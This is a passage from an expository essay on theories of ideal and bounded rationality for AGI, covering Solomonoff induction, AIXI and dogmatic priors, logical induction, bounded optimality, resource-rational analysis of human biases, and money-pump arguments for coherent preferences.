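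A bird-watcher with this prior could still expect the 101st raven not to be black, but she could not keep making that mistake forever. The hypotheses on which the first non-black raven is still to come share a limited amount of credence, and each black raven she sees removes some of it.

The guarantee depends only slightly on the choice of computer. A program for one universal computer will run on another with the help of a compiler, so switching computers changes K by at most the compiler's length. But the resulting handicap can still matter in practice. Suppose a reasoner's prior disfavours the truth by 100 bits relative to one rival, and each observation supplies one bit of evidence, meaning it is twice as likely under the truth as under the rival. Each observation then doubles the odds in favour of the truth, so the reasoner needs 100 observations to consider the two equally likely.

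| Observations | Odds in favour of the truth | Credence in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2^100 | about 8 × 10^−31 |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | about 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 110 | 1,024 to 1 | about 99.9% |

The reasoner is nearly certain of a falsehood for the first 90 observations, and nearly certain of the truth 20 observations later. These 110 observations take less than two minutes if one arrives each second, but more than a century if one arrives each year, as with some data about climate or the economy. A faster processor does the calculations sooner, but it doesn't make the observations arrive any earlier.

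No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Calculating M(x) requires determining which programs eventually print x, and some programs run for a very long time with no sign of whether they ever will. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those that print x. This total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell in general how far below M(x) it still is.

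### AIXI and the priors that stop it learning

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. At each step the agent chooses an action a and receives a percept e, made up of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis is now an environment ν, which gives the probability of every series of percepts for any series of actions. AIXI combines, roughly speaking, all the environments that a program could simulate into a single mixture:

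ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e | a)

It then follows the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γ_t × r_t under this mixture, where the discount γ_t gives distant rewards less weight. So AIXI maximises expected utility, with reward as the utility and Solomonoff's preference for simplicity as the prior.

AIXI is even further from being computable than Solomonoff induction. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's choice, even if nobody needs to know when it has settled. Leike also proves that a program can do this for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, since that agent doesn't have to determine which of two nearly equal actions is better.

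Armstrong described AIXI as an agent that no other can outperform by more than a finite constant. Solomonoff induction has a guarantee of this sort for prediction, but Leike and Hutter show that it does not carry over to action. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Choose any policy π that a computer can follow, however foolish. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent deviates. The new prior mixes the two:

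ξ' = ½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Say that ε is 0.01. While the agent follows π, both environments predict the same percepts, so no observation favours one over the other. The agent's credence in ν therefore stays at 1 / (1 + ε), or about 99%. Deviating has at most a 1% chance of leading to any reward at all, so its expected value is below 0.01. If the agent expects π to earn an average reward of 0.3, it will stick to π. It will do so even if deviating would in fact earn a reward of 1 for ever, and the only way to discover this is to deviate.

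In the example of the 100 bits, the agent could correct its prior over time because each observation supplied one bit, but here observations supply no information. Unlimited computation would not help either, because the agent has already calculated everything correctly. A doctor who believes that patients with some illness will die unless she bleeds them is in the same position. She bleeds every patient, so she expects the recoveries she sees. She could discover her mistake only by not bleeding a patient, which would be reckless given what she believes.

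A small change of reference computer can do this damage. A computer that yields the dogmatic prior needs only −log2(ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run programs written for the original one, which is seven bits when ε is 0.01. Those seven bits lead to at most seven more mistakes in sequence prediction, but they can make AIXI follow π for its whole lifetime.

Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. If π gets every third bit right and no others, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will also get only a third right, which is worse than random guessing. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, it predicts well, because no threat of later punishment can deter it.

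The dogmatic agent meets several common standards of rationality. Its beliefs obey the axioms of probability, it updates them by conditionalization, and it maximises expected utility. Leike and Hutter also note that AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges to the truth. So the agent can have coherent beliefs, including accurate ones about the consequences of its actions, and still miss nearly all the reward it could have had.

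An engineer might object that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. They hope their results will help people define a natural reference computer, but so far nobody has managed to. In 2010 Markus Müller tried ranking universal computers by how easily they simulate each other, and found that the procedure gives no stable answer. Designers could require short compilers in both directions between their computer and a standard one, but they would still have to choose the standard. Engineers can surely avoid the extreme case, since they would notice an agent that never tried anything new, but a milder bias against some useful action would be harder to notice.

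Other definitions of a best agent are no more successful. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the same choice of computer. An agent is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy has it too. For any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival, so no rival can do at least as well everywhere.

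### Agents that keep exploring

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try things it expects to be bad. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that picks an environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current credences, and acts for a while as if that environment were certainly the true one. It then updates its credences and picks again.

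In the dogmatic example, such an agent would pick the punishing environment about 99% of the time and follow π, but about once in a hundred periods it would pick the other environment and do whatever was best there. If that means deviating from π, the chance that it deviates at least once within 300 periods is about 95%. If no punishment follows, the agent permanently rules out the punishing environment. Leike and colleagues prove that, whichever environment in its class is the real one, the expected gap between this agent's prospects and the best available prospects shrinks to zero. They can't say how quickly, and think a definite rate is probably impossible for such a large class of environments.

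The guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent only with the best that anyone could do from the agent's present position. If the punishment is real, the agent earns nothing for ever after one deviation, but it still counts as behaving optimally because nobody else in its position could earn anything either. A stricter measure is regret, the total reward the agent has given up compared with the best policy from the start. To show that average regret per step shrinks to zero, Leike and colleagues must assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

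Many real-world mistakes are irreversible. An earlier design, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, and Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) generalises the point. An agent whose behaviour is to become optimal in every environment has to try everything and can never stop testing whether some neglected action has become worthwhile. The theorem states that every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls being incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a state that gives near-maximal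 reward for ever, since it could safely stop exploring there. For all existing designs of this kind, the conclusion holds even without that assumption.

A designer therefore has to choose between caution, which can preserve a mistaken prior forever, and exploration, which can be fatal. People face the same choice, and they usually avoid the worst outcomes because they know something about which experiments are safe. An AGI could do the same, but no theorem guarantees that its beliefs about what is safe would be correct.

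### Whether the algorithms explain where ideas come from

Solomonoff induction seems to answer the complaint against Bayesians that conditionalization can't produce a new theory. It gives some credence in advance to every program that makes predictions, including one that computes the motions of the planets from general relativity. If a physicist had used this method in 1900, Mercury's orbit would have raised their credence in that program.

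Critical rationalists, who hold that no algorithm leads automatically to rational beliefs, can reply that the list contains general relativity only because it contains everything. Pointing out that a theory is one of the possible strings of symbols doesn't explain how to discover it. The method avoids searching by assuming that the reasoner can run every program at once. A real computer would have to try programs one at a time, and a blind search among programs is as hopeless as one among sentences. A practical system needs some way of reaching the promising programs early, and critical rationalists call this conjecture.

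This is a good objection to Solomonoff induction as an account of how an AGI could get its ideas. It is a weaker objection to using the method to judge ideas already proposed, because there are then only a few competing theories, and a reasoner can compare how simple they are and how well they fit the data.

Critical rationalists would also object that a program that predicts where Mercury will be does not explain why it is there. A Bayesian can answer that any short program that predicts planets, falling stones and the bending of starlight would probably have to contain something like the structure of general relativity. That seems likely for physics, but someone would still have to read the program and understand it.

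### Logical induction

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are ideals for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask what a reasoner should believe about mathematical claims she is still working out. Their example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A logically omniscient reasoner would know whether this is true, but one who has not calculated the digit should give it a probability of about 10%.

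The theory treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner posts a price for each sentence's share, and a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A slow process of deduction, something like the work of a community of mathematicians, produces a growing list of theorems. Imaginary traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices, using any strategy that a computer can compute in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

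A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss counts as possible if the theorems published so far don't rule it out. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, but every share it buys after that is certain to earn a profit of 50 cents. A trader can also profit without any share paying out. Suppose deduction establishes that at least one of two sentences is true, without settling which, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader who buys ten shares of each pays $5 for shares that are together worth at least $10.

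A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits her. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer program and prove that it meets the criterion. The program lists all the permitted traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those later in the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices, so between a price at which the large trader would buy a share and one at which it would sell, there is a price at which it does neither. The large trader's total gain therefore never reaches $1. Since the large trader could exploit the program if any single permitted trader could, no permitted trader can exploit it.

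Many attractive properties follow from the criterion:

- In the limit, the prices are coherent. The price of every theorem approaches $1, and the price of every contradiction approaches zero.
- The program learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose some slow calculation always gives 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Eventually the program will be nearly certain by day n that the nth run will give one of those answers, even if the run itself would take far longer than n days.
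- If the digits of π have no pattern that a fast program could find, it comes to give each distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to a computable ideal of reasoning about mathematics, but it guarantees very little about the prices on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on a finite number of days doesn't affect whether a program meets the criterion, so a program could price every theorem at zero for its first billion days and still meet it.

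There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a deadline after which the price would stay within that margin of $1. It could then test whether any sentence was a theorem by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a margin that the price is outside after the deadline. One search must succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But for theories that can describe computation, such as arithmetic, no program can decide which sentences are theorems, so no program can calculate the deadlines either.

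Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It wastes computing time and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. A later summary, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents logical induction as a partial solution. A designer who built an AGI this way would know that its beliefs about arithmetic must eventually become correct, but not whether this would happen within the century.

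### A limit on accurate and trusted systems

Logical inductors make mistakes as they approach the truth. A more cautious system could answer only when it was certain. But *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, under strict definitions of those terms. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know" any number of times. People trust it if they assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution. An accurate system that people trust therefore has no chance of solving some problems that they can provably solve.

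The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Turing. Let A be a system that examines computer programs and certifies some of them as always halting. Now consider a program G, whose input is a program P together with a record of A's working. G follows these steps:

1. If the record is not a genuine record of A examining P, stop.
2. If the record does not end with A certifying P, stop.
3. Otherwise, run P on this same input, and output something different from whatever P outputs.

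If A is accurate, G always halts, because it only runs programs that A has correctly certified. But A can never certify G. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself together with the record of that certification. G would then reach the third step and have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. People who trust A can nevertheless use this argument to prove that G always halts.

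Faster hardware does not remove the problem. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within T steps. People who trust the system have a short proof of this, but the system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. For a faster system, there is another such program with a larger T. Relaxing the standard of accuracy doesn't help much either. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that only need to give a probability within 0.25 of the right one. For any such system that always halts, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system never gives an answer about it.

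The theorem is correct, but its definition of human-level reasoning is far stricter than the usual one. A system that solves all but one of the problems people can solve still doesn't meet it. The problems that systems fail on are ones that mathematicians construct by referring to the system itself, so a system could fall short of the definition without ever making a mistake about breast cancer screening.

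The theorem also probably doesn't show anything special about people. They prove that G halts by assuming that A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, G may run for ever. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general, and they accept that engineers could build a second system that solves the first one's problem. The second system would have its own problem that it could not solve. If a person's reasoning could also be written as a program, the same construction would produce a problem that she could not solve without risking error, although a friend who trusted her could.

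## What rationality requires of a mind with limited time and memory

No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI, and logical induction guarantees good beliefs only after some unknown amount of time. None of them specifies how a reasoner with an hour to think should use it. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have therefore proposed other standards, which treat the time and memory used in thinking as part of the problem.

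### Stopping at a good enough option

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon suggested that a chooser with limited time should take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, a strategy he later named satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level in advance and stops at the first option that reaches it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who must pick one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five.

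Whether this is sensible depends on the value of the time she spends looking and on where she sets the level. Suppose that flats range evenly in value from 0 to 100 for a particular tenant, and that each viewing takes time he values at 2 points. If the best flat so far is worth 80, the next one has a 20% chance of being better, by 10 points on average. Another viewing would then gain him an average of 2 points, which equals the value of the time it takes. So he should take the first flat worth 80 or more. If he valued the time at only half a point, he should wait for one worth at least 90.

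Satisficing is the best possible method here, but Simon had no general way to tell when another method would do better. In *Humans*, a talk published by Edge, Griffiths mentions a letter in which Simon made clear that he had deliberately left his term "bounded rationality" vague to make people think about alternatives.

### Whether to go on thinking

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard. He called the ordinary maximising of expected utility "type I" rationality. "Type II" rationality is the same thing "taking into account deliberation costs". A type II reasoner treats each piece of thinking as something to buy if it is worth the price:

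value of a computation = expected utility of the act chosen after it − expected utility of the act chosen without it − cost of the time it takes

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge, which she values at 10, and a tunnel. If she thought about the traffic for a minute, she would have a 20% chance of realising that the tunnel is worth 15 and an 80% chance of realising that it is worth 6.25. Her present estimate of the tunnel is therefore 8, so without further thought she would take the bridge. Thinking has a 20% chance of improving her choice by 5 points, so it is worth 1 point on average, and she should do it if she values the minute at less than that. If nothing she could learn would raise her estimate of the tunnel above 10, thinking about it would be worthless, however much more accurate her beliefs became.

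But the driver also spent time working out whether to think. She could ask whether that calculation was worth making, then whether that question was worth asking, and so on. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian described how this regress affects a chess program with a time limit for each move. Of all the sets of positions it has time to examine, a type II program would examine the one that leads to the best move. Working out which set that is may be harder than choosing a move. Good himself suggested a fairly simple rule for chess, but it was far from optimal, and it is hard to see what would justify using it in a type II program that considers only its current decision.

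A reasoner who stops thinking exactly when she should will still often have incoherent beliefs. A chess player might give a 50% chance that a sacrifice wins, think for five minutes, and raise this to 90%. She has observed nothing new, and the rules she already knew determine whether it wins. I. J. Good called such time-limited estimates dynamic probabilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that they cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because satisfying those laws takes computation.

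### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging programs instead of single decisions. Take a machine M, the set L of all programs that M can run, and a set of environments **E** with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), for l in L

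which means the program in L with the highest expected utility. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain any representation of it.

Such a program always exists. An eight-megabyte memory, for example, can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results against human grandmasters under tournament rules. This program might spend some of its time deciding how to spend the rest, but only if that improved its results on average. It would not have to work out during a game whether this was worthwhile.

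A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose an excellent move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian say such a program has only calculative rationality, meaning it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started.

The best program depends on the machine. In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures for the same task, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline will fall at a random moment in the next ten seconds. If the agent runs only the slowest procedure, it finishes in time 30% of the time, and its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes in time half the time and scores 0.25, so the procedure with the most valuable answer is not the best one to use. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes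 3.5 seconds and scores 0.455, against 0.375 for the middle one, so the slowest becomes the better choice.

An agent can also run a quick procedure first and then a slower one, so that it has some answer ready if the deadline comes early. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. At the best arrival rate, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra hardware.

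Bounded optimality doesn't require a program to hold any particular beliefs, or to have beliefs at all. Sometimes a false belief leads to better results. Griffiths describes someone with a twenty-year career ahead of her who can plan only five years of it. If she judges her chances accurately, she will pass over a path that is unlikely to succeed and whose large rewards come after those five years. If she overrates her chances, she will try more such paths and fail at many of them, but she may be in a position to collect the later rewards. The best design for an AGI with limited foresight might therefore make it overconfident.

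### Deciding from a few samples

When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked to estimate its total baking time, their median answer is close to an ideal Bayesian's. But the individual answers are spread out much as real baking times are, as if each person had remembered one or two cakes and answered from those. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask whether deciding from so few samples could be sensible.

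Consider an agent choosing between A and B. Its beliefs are accurate, and according to them A is right with probability 0.7. But it can't read this number off directly. It can only imagine how things might turn out, one case at a time, and each imagined case favours A with probability 0.7. It imagines an odd number of cases and goes with the majority. If p is the probability that A is right and q is the probability that most of its samples favour A, the agent chooses correctly with probability

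q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

With one sample, q is 0.7, and the agent is right 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. With three, q rises to 0.784 and the agent is right 61.4% of the time. With unlimited samples, it would always choose A and be right 70% of the time. Now suppose acting takes one unit of time and the agent faces one such decision after another.

| Samples per decision | Chance of a correct choice | Correct choices per unit of time, if a sample takes 0.1 | Correct choices per unit of time, if a sample takes 0.01 |
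|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.527 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 0.472 | 0.596 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 0.382 | 0.607 |

If a sample takes 0.1, the agent does best with a single sample, although it then makes the wrong choice 42% of the time. If a sample takes 0.01, three samples are better than one, and seven are best. The best number also depends on how much harm a wrong choice does. In the table, a wrong choice only wastes time. If each wrong choice also cancelled out a right one, the agent should take five samples at 0.1 each.

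People seem to take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues compared 25 earlier studies in which people predicted which of two outcomes would occur, and found a correlation of 0.61 between how much people could gain by deciding better and how many samples they seemed to take. This is only moderate evidence, because the researchers assumed that people were sampling, then inferred the number of samples from their choices.

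A few samples can also miss a rare disaster. In Russian roulette, one chamber in six holds a bullet. Someone who imagines three spins of the drum has a 58% chance of never imagining the bullet, and would need to imagine 38 spins to have a 99.9% chance of imagining it. Griffiths recommends sampling outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the absolute value of their utility. If surviving and proving one's bravado is worth 1 and death is worth −1,000, the bullet will come to mind more than 99% of the time, and a single sample will nearly always be enough to make the person refuse the game.

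This method creates a bias. Someone who judges how likely an event is by how readily it comes to mind will overestimate how common shark attacks and plane crashes are. She may still make better decisions about swimming and flying than someone who samples a few outcomes in proportion to their real frequency, since those samples would nearly always leave out the disasters.

### Biases that save effort

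Lieder and Griffiths turn this kind of reasoning into a general method for explaining human thought, which they call resource-rational analysis. A researcher first describes the problem that some mental ability solves, then lists the basic operations available to the mind and what each one costs. Next, she derives the best strategy that the mind could build from those operations:

h* = argmax E[utility of the result − cost of the time and effort used], for h in the set of strategies the brain can carry out

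She then compares the strategy's predictions with what people do. If they don't match, she revises her assumptions about the problem or the mind's limits and starts again. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved this equation, at least roughly, for most everyday decisions, so people don't have to solve it in their heads.

This method can explain the anchoring bias, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they start from. Suppose someone wants to estimate the boiling point of water at the top of Everest, which is about 70 °C. She starts from the 100 °C she remembers for sea level and adjusts downwards. Suppose also that each adjustment halves the remaining error, and is worth the effort to her only if it removes at least 3 degrees. Her first three adjustments remove 15, 7.5 and 3.75 degrees. A fourth would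 remove less than 2, so she stops at about 74 °C. She was right to stop, but her answer is too high, and she will err towards her starting point whenever she estimates this way.

If each adjustment took her a tenth of the effort, she would make six and stop within half a degree of the truth, with a smaller bias in the same direction. Vul and colleagues mention a related argument that Lieder, Griffiths and Noah Goodman made in 2012. Many sampling methods produce each sample by altering the previous one, so early samples resemble the starting point. When each sample takes a lot of effort, it is best to stop while some bias toward the starting point remains.

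A stopping rule explains why estimates stay near the starting point, but it doesn't explain every choice of starting point. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Everybody knew that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, so an efficient reasoner has no obvious reason to start from the number it showed.

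### How an AGI's errors would differ from ours

An AGI that used its resources as well as possible would still make mistakes by the ideal standard, and some of them would be biases. These would differ from ours because its limits would be different. Griffiths compares Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess in 1997. He estimates that Kasparov could evaluate about three moves a second and Deep Blue about 100,000. His figure for Deep Blue is far too low, as IBM's own was 200 million positions a second. In the discussion after Griffiths's talk, the physicist Neil Gershenfeld called the comparison misleading because each of Kasparov's evaluations takes in much more than one of Deep Blue's. But the two clearly had different resources, and a method that suited one would not have suited the other.

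Griffiths also suggests that people set subgoals, such as finding a key to open a door later, because they can't plan very far ahead. An agent that could plan ahead without limit wouldn't need subgoals. One that could plan further ahead than we can, but still only so far, would probably divide problems in different places and overlook different things.

Whether a faster AGI would make fewer errors depends on how it uses its speed. In the sampling example, the best number of samples depends only on how long a sample takes compared with an action. If an AGI imagines outcomes a thousand times faster than a person but also acts a thousand times faster, it should still decide from one sample. It will make a thousand times as many decisions and still get 42% of them wrong. A person who needs one careful answer from such a system would want it to take more samples than would maximise its output.

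Bounded optimality is also relative to a set of environments. The best chess program for beating grandmasters may have a weakness that grandmasters never exploit but a beginner exploits by accident. Similarly, an AGI that was bounded-optimal for the situations its designers expected could make systematic mistakes in others.

### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) examines how an agent with limited computing power should learn from a long series of decisions. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Bayesian decision theory offers no method except calculating the digit, which probably no computer can do. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, because a digit that nobody can predict is worth about 0.5.

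In their theory, the agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also consults a set of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
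- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it by following its recommendations again and again, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises grows without limit.

The agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise only if it has good evidence that the hypothesis breaks its promises.

Now the agent chooses each time between a new remote digit of π and a guaranteed payment x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. The payment always delivers that amount, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, they pay more on average than this hypothesis promises, so the estimate must eventually be at least about 0.5 too. But the agent can't keep overestimating, so it has to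 earn as much as it estimates. It can do so only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5, apart from an ever smaller share of exceptions.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can meet these conditions. Their algorithm auctions each decision among the hypotheses. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised, and keeps the reward the option yields. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can no longer bid high. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so none is shut out forever, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. The algorithm needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges.

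The theory also covers a choice that makes ordinary decision theory contradict itself. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option here and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knows every logical truth knows what its own program will do. If it knows that it will take the 0.5, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that. If it knows that it will take the other option, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the 0.5. An agent that meets the two conditions avoids this contradiction by learning from the rewards it gets, and ends up taking the 0.5 almost every time.

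Like logical induction, these results have the weakness of describing the agent only in the long run. The theory also covers only agents that try to maximise their immediate reward, and it assumes there will always be another decision. Because the agent has to keep testing tempting promises before it can reject them, it risks making irreversible mistakes, as do other agents that never stop exploring.

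### Whether these standards excuse every error

Critics can object that a standard of rationality that allows for limits can excuse anything. If somebody guesses at random, a researcher can say that thinking would have taken him too much effort. Lieder and Griffiths's method is open to this objection because a researcher whose predictions fail may change her assumptions about the mind's limits and try again. They reply, in effect, that the method is a tool for finding models of thought, not a new standard for judging people. They also think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

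The objection succeeds against any analysis that infers how much time and effort thinking takes from the behaviour it is meant to explain, but it fails if researchers can measure this separately. In some experiments, people earn money by judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and researchers can calculate how long a person should watch to earn the most. Lieder and Griffiths report that people watch for longer than that, so people can fail the standard by thinking too much. Griffiths also accepts that some bad choices have other causes. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that people knowingly eat unhealthy amounts of sugar and fat, Griffiths answered that he didn't claim to explain all such behaviour.

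It is harder to decide what counts as a limit. Lieder and Griffiths mention a mind that can count and recall memories but can't apply Bayes' theorem. Most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists couldn't apply it either before their training session. Whether that excuses their answers depends on whether the standard treats a person's ideas as fixed. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is stricter, because it holds only the machine fixed and compares every program the machine could run. The gynaecologists were wrong by that standard, and so is a chess program that values a knight above a queen.

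### Whether anyone could find the best program

The stricter standard is also harder to apply. To certify a program as bounded-optimal, someone would have to show that no other program is better, and there are 2^67,108,864 possible programs for a machine with eight megabytes of memory. The regress also returns, because a designer has to decide how long to keep looking for a better program. An AGI looking for a better program for itself would use time it could spend on other things. Oesterheld and colleagues think that no theory could specify the best way to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any problem whatever.

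Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably out of reach except for simple agents like their mail sorter, so they propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, in sufficiently complex environments, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine. Such a program is "basically along the right lines" and only needs better hardware.

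For some problems they can construct such a program. Suppose an agent has a good procedure for each known deadline but doesn't know when the deadline will be. It can run the procedure for a one-second deadline, then those for two, four, eight and sixteen seconds, and so on, and give its best answer so far when the deadline comes. In the worst case, the deadline falls just after eight seconds, and the agent needs the sixteen-second procedure to be sure of matching a rival designed for that exact deadline. Finishing that procedure takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds in total, a little under four times the deadline, so a machine four times as fast is always enough.

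This construction needs good procedures to start with. Russell and Subramanian show that an agent can learn them from experience in simple cases. If each learned procedure is within some margin of the best one that takes the same time, and the agent's estimates of their quality are within another margin, the finished program falls short of the best by at most the first margin plus twice the second. Nobody knows how to calculate these margins for a system as complicated as an AGI. Engineers can still run two programs on the same machine, in the same environments, and keep the one that does better, but they won't learn how far either is from the best.

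## Whether the threat of exploitation would make an AI coherent

Engineers who can't find the best program may not need to find a coherent one either. If an AI with inconsistent beliefs or preferences kept losing money to anyone who noticed, then its designers, or the AI itself, would have a reason to remove the inconsistency. Many writers on AI risk therefore expect a capable AGI to behave like an expected utility maximiser, whatever algorithms it runs. Their argument has three steps:

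1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will, in some situations, make choices that leave it worse off for certain.
2. A capable AGI would not make such choices.
3. So a capable AGI would behave as if it maximised expected utility.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the main statement of this argument in AI theory. Its conclusion is only about behaviour, so an AGI need not contain a utility function or calculate with one.

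### Two ways to lose for certain

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that together are certain to leave it worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic negotiating a job in 1955. She could be a full professor on $5,000 (contract A), an associate professor on $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (C). She will give up $500 for a grander title, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But $1,000 matters more to her than prestige, so she prefers C to A. Suppose she holds contract A and will pay the dean $1 for any swap she likes. She pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with contract A again and $3 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

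Inconsistent beliefs can also guarantee a loss, through a set of bets called a Dutch book. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. It will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. The two bets cost $1.20 and return $1 in total, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both bets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1. The agent is safe from both tricks only if its credences sum to 1, as the axioms of probability require.

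Yudkowsky also works through a case with three bets. Put in terms of the weather, the agent prices them as follows:

- a bet that returns $1 if it rains, at 60 cents
- a bet that returns $1 if there is a flood, with a refund if it doesn't rain, at 70 cents
- a bet that returns $1 if it rains and there is a flood, at 20 cents

The last price should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A bookmaker can sell the agent ten of each of the two expensive bets and buy ten of the cheap one from it. He gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not there is a flood.

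Sensible people do not offer to buy and sell bets at the same price, because better-informed people would take whichever side was profitable. Yudkowsky accepts this and treats the bets as shorthand for other choices under uncertainty. The agent with a credence of 0.6 in both rain and no rain would also give up an apple for 0.9 of an apple if it rains and 0.9 if it doesn't, because it would expect to get 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.08 apples in return.

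### Which axioms the pumps support

The academic could have protected herself by thinking ahead. If she knows that the dean will offer her C, then B, then A, she can see that if she accepts B, she will end up paying for A. She prefers C to that, so she takes C and turns down B.

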